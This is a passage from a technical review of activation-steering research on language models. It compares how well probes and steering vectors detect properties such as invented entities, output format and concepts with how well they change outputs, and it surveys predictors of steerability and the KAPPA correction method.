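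Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with probe weights, difference-of-means directions, and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely. In their tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 problems. The trained vector corrected 5 answers and spoiled 3 that had been right, the difference-of-means direction corrected 5 and spoiled 4, and the probe's direction, applied to all 22 heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

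This is a stricter test than most because the vectors were trained for steering, so their failure cannot be explained by the reuse of a direction trained for detection. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports the same difficulty after trying seven ways to choose a direction. One of them, a small adapter trained by reinforcement learning, earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. Both studies suggest that a single fixed change helps little when different problems need different next steps, though one study used a tiny model and the other ran only small tests.

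In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. They tried six strengths on each model, and not one wrong answer became right. Their probes were weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models the probability of the generated answer was a better detector. They steered at only one layer and one token position. The correction rate of zero doesn't show whether steering changed answers without fixing them or changed almost nothing.

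### A direction that both detects and controls output format

Galeone and colleagues began with a case where steering worked. When they asked the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B for JSON, a data format whose records open with a brace, it always wrapped the JSON in code fences (lines starting with three backticks). They subtracted the unembedding weights for the fence from those for the brace and scaled the difference to length 1.

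A hidden state's position along this direction showed whether the model was about to write a fence. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 with a strength of 3.5 removed the fences from every reply and left the JSON valid and the sums correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

This success is less surprising than it sounds, because the direction has the same form as *u* in the formula for the logit margin. Apart from the final normalisation and whatever the last layers add, projecting a hidden state onto it gives the margin between the output scores for "brace" and "fence", and moving the hidden state along it raises that margin. Galeone and colleagues also computed a direction from hidden states, using the difference of means between replies with and without fences. Even for format, this direction was nearly at right angles to the one that worked for control.

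### Invented entities: what the perfect detector detects

The second experiment used 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

The probe's perfect score is partly due to the names, since "Norlandia" and "Karvistan" look made up. The length of the name's input embedding, which exists before the model does any processing, separated the groups with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues point out that one attention head could also tell obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But rare names also look different from common ones, and the researchers did not test a classifier that saw only the text.

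Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, ran a spelling control on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones with names of similar token length. A classifier using letter patterns reached an AUROC of 0.786, while probes on four larger models reached 0.859 to 0.934. Hidden states therefore contain more than the spelling reveals, although spelling alone separates real from invented names fairly well.

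Even perfect detection of invented names would not be enough to detect errors, because the model sometimes declines to answer. Gemma declined about 30% of the questions about invented things, and the probe gave those questions the same label as the ones Gemma answered with a fabrication. Detecting that Norlandia is invented is enough to conclude that a confident answer about it would be wrong, but not to predict whether the model will give one.

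### The 83-degree angle

Galeone and colleagues wanted to know how closely the direction that detects invented entities lines up with the direction that produces a refusal. They built the refusal direction from the unembedding weights of hand-picked tokens, averaging those for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built two detection directions, the first of which was the difference between the mean hidden states for invented and real entities. The second also used hand-picked tokens, contrasting cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") with confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1").

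The hand-picked detector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction, or an angle of about 83 degrees. The difference-of-means detector had a cosine similarity of −0.06. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

Overlap between the word lists can explain most of the 0.12 cosine. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If the tokens' weights were all the same length and different tokens' weights were unrelated, "I" and "The" would each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product of the two directions and "It" would subtract 0.05, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions, √0.4 and √0.5, gives a cosine of 0.11. This is only a rough estimate because real token weights are related, but it shows that overlapping lists are enough to produce a small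 positive cosine.

Galeone and colleagues found similar values, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models from three families, and an almost identical value in Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction training (0.1197 and 0.1200). They take this consistency as a sign that pretraining determines the geometry. But they used the same word lists for every model, so the overlap would produce a similar value each time.

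### Steering with each detector

Galeone and colleagues steered with both detectors and got opposite effects. Adding the hand-picked direction at layers 20 to 25 with a strength of 15, about a fifth of the hidden state's length, cut fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. This direction is built to promote words such as "Unfortunately", so it acts on the opening of the reply, as the format direction does.

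Adding the difference-of-means direction made fabrication more common. According to the paper, the detecting direction raises the scores of openings such as "The" and lowers those of words that begin refusals. The paper does not report the effect of subtracting it. Copying also dominated the model's prediction at the last layer. After the Norlandia question, the model gave "Nor" a probability of about 99%, and removing the detecting direction barely changed this. The same copying occurred with real entities, so copying alone can't explain why the model gets the invented ones wrong.

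Amplifying a single SAE feature that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones did not increase refusals either, even at 50 times its normal level. Other SAE features in Gemma 2 2B can increase refusals, however. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the same family of SAEs that was active on unfamiliar films, cities, songs and athletes. When they added its direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The vector they added was about twice as long as the hidden state. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, so it controlled refusals without making them more accurate.

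### A 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues then tried mixing detection with control. They rotated the hand-picked detector *d* towards the refusal direction by an angle θ:

*d*(θ) = cos θ · *d* + sin θ · *r*

*r* is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to *d*, scaled to length 1. At 15 degrees, the mixture is 0.97 parts detector and 0.26 parts refusal. They chose this angle after testing six on 20 invented and 20 real entities. All six raised the refusal rate on invented entities from 60% without steering to between 80% and 90%. The unrotated detector produced a refusal rate of 85% and the 15-degree version 90%, a difference of one question.

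On a harder set of 115 new questions, the 15-degree vector gave these results:

| Questions | Without steering | With the rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| Names that are obviously invented (30) | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| Invented facts with plausible details (30) | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| Well-known real facts (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
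| Real names that sound invented (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Fabricated answers fell from 44 to 20, with one new refusal on a real question. That is a far better balance of corrections and disruptions than any of Liu's steering vectors achieved. The test did not include the unrotated detector at the same strength, so it does not show that the rotation was responsible. The earlier comparison of angles suggests that most of the benefit may have come from the cautious words in the hand-picked list.

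The approach worked to varying degrees on other models. In a test with 15 invented and 15 real entities, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's corresponding vector raised refusals on the invented entities from about 40% to 93%, with no refusals on the real ones. Llama 3.2 1B already declined every question about an invented entity, so the researchers reversed the vector, and the model then made up answers 80% of the time. The intervention had little effect on Gemma 2 9B. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 15, so each model needed its own calibration.

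### Why the angle does not predict steerability

These models had similar angles but behaved very differently, from Llama's consistent refusals to Gemma's frequent fabrications. Larger tests show comparable differences between model families. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about concepts that do not exist, Gemma 3 gave made-up answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Models that declined more of these questions also tended to decline more about real concepts, so a low fabrication rate can partly reflect general caution. Wording also affected the rate, which across the main models was 16.2% when the question asked whether the concept exists and 33.4% when it asked what the concept means.

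Galeone and colleagues had considered using the angle to predict which behaviours researchers can steer, but they conclude that it does not work. Format is easy to steer, yet its cosine was also close to chance when they measured it in the same way as invented entities, with a detector learned from hidden states. There is also no single detecting direction to measure from, since their two detectors both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly but lay about 83 degrees apart. They did find a functional difference, in that the direction that controls format also detects it almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

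Brzezinka's steering experiment is a counterexample to any rule based on the angle between directions. In Gemma 4 12B, the direction from unfamiliar to well-known athletes had a cosine of −0.14 with a refusal direction, about as far from alignment as in Galeone and colleagues' study. Steering against the familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering along it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random vectors of the same length garbled the text without producing refusals. Each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka tested the steering on the same athletes used to compute the direction.

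This steering strongly affects refusals, but that alone does not correct errors. The same intervention that ended refusals about unknown athletes also ended the few about well-known ones. To reduce errors, an intervention has to increase refusals for unfamiliar names without affecting responses about familiar ones. The hand-picked vectors for Gemma 2 2B came closer to this on Galeone and colleagues' questions.

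### A weak signal, a perfect signal and the same push for every question

The contrast between the two studies comes as much from the task as from the quality of the signal. The right response to a question about Norlandia, Karvistan or any other invented country is much the same, so one fixed vector could in principle correct all of these errors. On a medical exam, the right option changes from question to question, and a vector pointing from wrong answers to right ones contains no information about which option is correct.

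The medical study doesn't show that strong signals are useless for steering, because its signal was weak and a fixed vector was unlikely to work on its task. The study of invented entities is a fairer test of whether detection allows correction. Steering with its difference-of-means detector made fabrication worse. The word-based vectors that helped were derived from the output vocabulary, not the hidden states.

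A system could also use the probe without steering, by replacing the model's reply with "I don't know of this" whenever the probe flags an invented name. With the right threshold, this would have made no mistakes on the 100 questions used to evaluate the probe. On a medical exam, the same fixed reply would only be useful for abstaining.

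## What predicts whether changing a representation will change the output

Researchers need to run the same test on many properties to learn what separates a direction that changes the output from one that only detects a property. Steering trials on one kind of error at a time cannot show this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored nine methods on both detection and steering for the same 500 concepts. Several later papers try to explain the mismatch it found between detection and steering, or to predict when steering will work.

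### Detection and steering on the same 500 concepts

AxBench takes its concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", from the labels of SAE features in two instruction-trained models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies. Most methods learn a direction from these texts. The detection test uses about 72 more texts per concept, including hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

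In the steering test, the model answers ten general instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. These are some of the averages over two layers in each model:

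| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
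| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe and the difference-of-means direction detected concepts equally well, but the difference-of-means direction scored more than twice as high at steering. Across all eight methods that use hidden states, the rank correlation between average detection and steering scores is about 0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few methods.

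The two SAE rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the choice of feature. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training texts raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

The detection scores may be too high for every method. Counting words did almost as well as reading hidden states. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary ones, so a detector could partly be picking up which model wrote the text. The hard negatives limit this shortcut in the test, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. But a direction learned from the training texts may still mix the concept with GPT-4o mini's style, and steering along it would then add both.

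Prompting was the best steering method. A language model wrote an instruction telling the steered model to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. On Gemma 2 9B this scored about 1.07 at both layers, while no steering vector exceeded 0.63.

### Newer results on the benchmark

Prompting no longer holds the top score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a form of steering. They ran models over the same reply with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The prompt had a large effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally at every token. They then trained a replacement for the prompt that sets its own strength at each token:

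*h*′ = *h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* determine the steering strength from the current hidden state. The best-performing version steers this way at every layer and is trained to make the steered hidden states match those the prompt produces. On AxBench's layer 20 concepts, it scored 0.871 on the 2B model, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the 9B model, where prompting scored 1.075.

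The gain on the 2B model came with noticeably less relevant replies. The method also did not consistently beat prompting at getting models to follow format instructions. Gemma 2 9B complied 71.9% of the time with the best steering version and 85.7% with a prompt.

Other results from Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the choice of direction explains much of the original shortfall. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the difference-of-means vector scored 0.322. A single fixed vector that they trained to imitate prompted hidden states, added in the same way, scored 0.903. On the 2B model, however, a vector trained the same way scored only 0.311.

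SAE features also steer better when researchers choose them for their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" without responding to it, and the steered model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

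Arad and colleagues found output features by amplifying each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much the probability of its associated words rose. Features rarely scored high on both input and output, and output features were concentrated in the last third of the layers. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

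Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered runs scored well above that baseline, so part of the gain comes from other differences in procedure. Each AxBench concept comes from a particular feature, so the filter seems to remove concepts instead of finding better features for them. If so, the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the averages for the other methods.

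Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, present some evidence that the topic a feature detects can, after all, predict the topic it steers the model towards. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Features that tracked a tag such as "baseball" usually steered the model towards that topic. On several sites, the steering scores were close to LoRA's published score, though still below prompting's. Leaving out the output score that Arad and colleagues devised made only a modest difference.

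These were common topics with simple labels, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's own concepts, so the comparison with LoRA is uneven. Still, the result suggests that bad automatic labels caused part of the poor SAE performance in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the language model judge gave some replies a concept rating of 0 even though they plainly included the concept, so small differences in AxBench scores may mean little.

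The mismatch between detection and steering also appears when a model receives conflicting instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B on such conflicts, for example when it is told to write in both the past tense and the present tense. The direction that best separated the cases at layer 12 reached a steering score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, reached 0.530. Such scores need to be checked against the text itself, because one setting appeared to score 0.276 when 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

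### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

These results show that detection is a poor guide to steering, but they don't show what a better guide would measure. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives one from the way a model turns logits into probabilities.

Suppose steering changes the logit of token *i* by *a*ᵢ. If the changes are small, the softmax function changes that token's probability *p*ᵢ by about

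*p*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)

where *ā* is the average of all the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Now let *r*ᵢ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of *r* and *a* under the model's probabilities. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

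change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(*a*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *a*)

Shafran and Geva name the factors as follows:

- Capacity, σ(*a*), measures how far the push moves the logits apart. The logit changes are *a* = *Jv*, where *v* is the steering vector and the matrix *J* (the Jacobian) gives the effect of a small change in the hidden state on every logit. If the later layers cancel or ignore *v*, capacity is zero.
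- Responsiveness, σ(*r*), depends on how probable the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of *q*, responsiveness is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is highest when *q* is one half and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain.
- Alignment, corr(*r*, *a*), runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over the others.

The table shows the effect of raising different logits by one unit. The vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is the concept token. In the last row, the concept token starts at a probability of 0.001 instead.

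| Logit raised by one unit | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | First-order change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| The first token's | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| All three | 0 | 0.46 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| The concept's, starting at 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.001 | +0.002 |

Raising the first token's logit has the highest capacity in the table, but it lowers the concept's probability. In the last row, the push is perfectly aligned but has almost no effect. Capacity is also low there, because changing the logit of a token the model almost never produces barely changes the overall distribution.

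When the only possible answers are YES and NO, the formula reduces to *q*(1 − *q*) times the change in the logit margin, where *q* is the probability of YES. A given change in the margin therefore has the largest effect when *q* is 0.5.

### Tests on 50 concepts

Shafran and Geva tested the factors on 50 concepts and four models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4.1 mini completed openings such as "The main takeaway is" with and without each concept. They counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared only in the completions with that concept.

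Capacity was concentrated in few directions. The researchers used the Jacobian and the output probabilities to calculate how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction, then summarised the result as an effective number of directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this number would be 1 if a single direction accounted for all the sensitivity and 3,584 if every direction contributed equally. The medians were between 23 and 47, about 1% of the dimensions of the hidden state. A random vector therefore mostly pushes in directions to which later layers barely respond. Difference-of-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes, which fits their better steering scores in AxBench.

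The evidence on responsiveness rules out only that steering promotes words that make no sense in context. Steering might still promote an unlikely but sensible answer. At steering strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most probable received about 94.5% of the added probability, and random directions gave much the same result. But Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so 2.5% of it is some 6,400 tokens, enough to include almost anything a fluent writer might put next.

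To study alignment, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept in each of several contexts. The best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from another context achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. Any fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between the different directions that work best in different contexts.

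One of their examples uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed the model towards "green" at different positions and measured the effect on the next word. The last position had the highest capacity, but an alignment of only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, alignment was 0.88, and the push had 3.2 times the effect it had at the last position.

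In the main test, the researchers calculated all three factors for passages of web text, steered with difference-of-means directions, and measured the change in the concept's probability. They counted the bottom quarter of each factor as low and the top quarter as high. Low capacity cut the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

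Part of this follows from the algebra, since a product is small when one of its factors is small. The test also shows that the first-order formula still works for pushes of realistic size, and that all three factors vary enough in ordinary text to matter. Calculating the factors requires a Jacobian for each context, so for a single prompt it may be easier to steer the model and look at the reply.

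Shafran and Geva use the capacity result to build what they call causal probes. They average the sensitivity calculation over many contexts, keep the 128 directions with the most capacity, and train a linear probe that can use only those. The median steering score was higher than an ordinary probe's by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

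A probe can exclude the directions that don't affect the output and still detect the concept nearly as well. The improved probes often steered the model only about as well as difference-of-means directions, which are much simpler to compute. Shafran and Geva scored replies for the concept and fluency but not for instruction-following, because the prompts were sentence openings rather than instructions.

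### What the logit lens predicts

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a predictor that requires no Jacobian and no training. It applies the logit lens at each layer to prompts with known one-word answers and counts how often the right word ranks first. Billa reasons that a steering vector works by adding to the scores of certain words, so it should work best where the hidden states already align with the output layer.

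Billa tested this on 24 families of simple questions, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. For each family, Billa took a difference-of-means vector from prompts with one answer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and measured how much the first answer's probability rose. A family's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the size of the rise, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

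The correlation depends on this design, and was only 0.18 across question types that differed in format and number of possible answers. It also comes partly from the families with the lowest logit-lens accuracy, where the lens detects nothing and steering has no effect. Among families with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two smaller models and at least 0.84 on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though each of these correlations is based on only 13 or 14 families.

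Billa adds a small nonlinear network, trained to correct the hidden state before the output layer reads it, and distinguishes three regimes:

| Nonlinear network | Logit lens | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The model does not yet represent the answer, and no steering will work |
| Succeeds | Fails | The answer is present in another form, and difference-of-means steering fails |
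| Succeeds | Succeeds | Difference-of-means steering works |

The middle regime explains why steering at the middle layer, which researchers often choose by habit, commonly disappoints. By layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the network had passed 50% accuracy on three of five question types, but the logit lens still recovered no answers of any type, and steering in the middle layers had little or no effect. An ordinary linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Steering at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate was at least 99.7% as effective as steering at the best layer for four of the five question types, but it had almost no effect for the fifth, geography.

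The nonlinear network is a doubtful test of what the model represents, because it was trained on examples of the task and may compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the hidden state. From layer 1 onwards, it recovered the next item in most sequences, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday".

The first regime also has exceptions. Nadaf's vectors sometimes steered models to answers that no decoder could find, probably because the vectors specified the task and later layers computed the answer. The logit lens can predict whether a vector will work when it promotes a particular word, but not when it starts a computation.

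Two of Billa's families were exceptions to the rule. For odd and even numbers, the steering vector did not point towards the word "odd" in the output layer. For gender, logit-lens accuracy was 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. That is probably not the cause, because under Shafran and Geva's formula a word with a probability of 0.4 is almost as responsive as it can be.

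### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

The logit lens gives one forecast per concept, but steering towards the same concept can work on one prompt and fail on the next. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, predict the outcome of each attempt. They generated 1.4 million replies by steering three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18.

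A language model sorted the replies into three groups: understeered, where the concept is missing; oversteered, where the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently; and successful. On a sample of 600 replies, its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Only 11% to 23% of steering attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the method. These rates average over all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they understate what a well-tuned vector can do. As the strength increased, successes became more common at first, but then the text broke down. The useful range of strengths differed widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Surface features, such as using emojis or capital letters, were harder to steer than a persona or a topic.

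Probe vectors did slightly better than difference-of-means vectors on two of the three models, the opposite of the AxBench ranking. The comparison is rough because the two methods were tested at different strengths. But probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength on two of the models, and a method can easily look ineffective if researchers test it at too low a strength.

The predictor, SteerBoost, needs only the first six tokens of a steered reply. Fan and colleagues run the model over the same tokens without steering and compare the two sets of hidden states at several layers. They measure, for example, how closely the steered state aligns with the steering vector and how much of the change still follows that vector after later layers. A set of decision trees then predicts which of the three outcomes will occur.

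For difference-of-means vectors, the macro-F1 score (average performance over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.80 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. SteerBoost recognised about nine in ten cases of oversteering. It was least reliable on successes, labelling 20% to 37% of them as understeering. More than three quarters of the predictive information came from the first two tokens. The direction in which the hidden state moved mattered more than the distance.

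SteerBoost's main use is to find a good strength without generating every reply in full. It ranks the available strengths by their predicted chance of success, and the researchers generate complete replies, starting with the most promising strengths, until the judge accepts a reply. With up to 20 attempts per prompt, this found a successful strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

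### Weighing the predictors

No study has compared these predictors on the same concepts and models, and each defines success differently:

| Predictor | What it needs | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | Labelled texts | A judge's rating of the reply | Rank correlation of about 0.29 across eight methods |
| Output score of an SAE feature | One run on a neutral prompt | A judge's rating of the reply | Steering score up from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another |
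| Capacity, responsiveness and alignment | A Jacobian for each context and a list of the concept's tokens | A rise in the probability of those tokens | Effect 84% smaller with low capacity and 95% smaller with low responsiveness |
| Logit-lens accuracy | Prompts with known one-word answers | A rise in the probability of one word | Rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 families |
| SteerBoost | Six steered tokens, after training on many labelled replies | A judge's choice of three labels | Macro-F1 of about 0.72 on new concepts |

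The predictors that work all take into account how later layers process a change to the representation. Simpler geometric measures leave this out. The angle between detecting and controlling directions in the study by Galeone and colleagues did not explain which vectors worked, and neither did the specificity ratio in Liu's medical study.

Billa seems to disagree with Shafran and Geva about whether steerability is a property of the concept. In Billa's data, one number per concept predicts most of the variation, and logit-lens accuracy measured on Gemma 2 2B predicts steering on Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as accuracy measured on Llama itself. Shafran and Geva conclude that a direction's effect depends on the context. They may disagree because Billa's prompts within a family follow the same template, so the context hardly varies, and because steering in Billa's data works in late layers, where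 Shafran and Geva found that directions transfer best. The results from Fan and colleagues fall in between, with large differences between concepts and smaller ones between prompts.

Someone choosing a vector to produce a single word can start by checking logit-lens accuracy, which takes the least computation. SteerBoost is more useful for long replies, where no single word defines success. The three factors are better for explaining why a vector failed, because they show whether its change did not reach the output, favoured the wrong words, or promoted something the model was very unlikely to write.

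### Promoting a concept and correcting an error

All these tests measure whether a push makes a chosen concept appear. Doing this is easier than correcting an error, because the researcher knows the target in advance and it stays the same for every prompt. A successful push can even create an error. Billa steered Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris, and the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In Shafran and Geva's boxes example, the push promotes "green" when the right answer is "blue".

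The covariance formula shows why adding the same vector on every question does not usually correct errors when the right answer varies between questions. Suppose the four options on a multiple-choice exam are correct equally often, and a model gives each a probability of 0.25. Raising the logit of option B by one unit adds about 0.19 to the probability of the right answer when B is correct and subtracts about 0.06 when another option is correct. Another option is correct three times as often as B, so the average change is zero. This applies to vectors that act directly on the options' scores. A vector that improved the reasoning before the answer could do better, but Liu found none among 29 configurations.

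Correction becomes as easy as promotion when the same response fixes every error, as with questions about invented countries. When the right answers differ, the difficulty also depends on how far the right answer's logit is below the wrong one's. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, raising the right answer's logit by about 0.5 makes them equal. If the right answer starts at 0.001, its logit has to rise by about 6.2. Errors with a small gap should be much easier to correct, but someone still has to know which logit to raise. SteerBoost's search has the same limitation, because a judge needs the right answer to recognise a correction, though not to see whether a reply contains emojis.

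Billa's figures suggest that many errors are of the harder kind. At the best layer, the logit lens ranked the right word first on 47% to 95% of the prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly, depending on the type of question, but on only 0% to 17% of those it answered wrongly. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because in the last layers the lens comes close to reading the model's own answer, which is wrong by definition on these prompts. The percentages also include only first-place rankings, so a right answer that came a close second would be missed. Billa did not steer the model towards the right answers on the prompts it got wrong, and none of the other studies counted corrections and disruptions, so their predictors remain untested on errors.

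## Interventions that closed part of the gap

When the right answer changes from question to question, something has to determine which way an intervention pushes each time. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) uses a probe for this. Its method, KAPPA, raised one model's accuracy on a test of truthfulness by almost 17 points, far more than any of Liu's steering vectors achieved on medical exams.

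### Making one probe agree with another

KAPPA works on multiple-choice questions and uses two linear probes, applied to the hidden state just before the model names an option. The knowledge probe learns from labelled examples to predict the correct option. The prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose, and is often more than 90% accurate. Each probe gives every option a score. KAPPA finds the hidden state closest to the original at which the prediction probe's scores equal the scores that the knowledge probe gave the original state.

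Let *W* be a matrix whose columns are the prediction probe's weights for each option. Moving the hidden state at right angles to all these columns would lengthen the change without affecting the prediction scores. The smallest change therefore has the form *Wc*, where *c* is a list with one number per option. This adds *W*ᵀ*Wc* to the prediction scores, and it has to add *t* − *p*. Solving for *c* gives the update

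*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(*t* − *p*)

With only one score, this is the formula Bhardwaj and colleagues used to set a probe's reading to a chosen value. In KAPPA, that value comes from a second probe.

Suppose again that true conclusions produce the hidden state (1, 3) and foils produce (−1, 3), and that the model's logit margin is the second number. The margin is 3 in both cases, so the model always answers YES. The knowledge probe reads the first number and the prediction probe reads the second. For a true conclusion, *t* is 1 and *p* is 3, so KAPPA subtracts 2 from the second number and produces (1, 1). For a foil, *t* is −1 and *p* is 3, so it subtracts 4 and produces (−1, −1). The margins are now 1 and −1, so the model answers both correctly.

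A fixed vector cannot do this, because it shifts both margins by the same amount. Subtracting 2 from the second number leaves both margins at 1, and subtracting 4 leaves both at −1. KAPPA works because it copies the number that differs between the two cases into the place that determines the output.

In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied *t* by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed three or six consecutive layers, so the changes did more than make the two sets of scores equal. With a factor of 30, the states in the example would become (1, 30) and (−1, −30). That change is large, even though it is the smallest that reaches its target. They applied the change at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then generated.

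### Gaps and gains by benchmark

Park and colleagues wanted to rule out a preference for a particular letter or position, which adjusting a threshold could have corrected. They tried 32 prompt formats for each benchmark, kept the one that gave the most balanced choices, and presented each question with its options in several orders. The table gives percent accuracy for the model's own answers, KAPPA on six layers, and the knowledge probe.

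| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | With KAPPA | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | With KAPPA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
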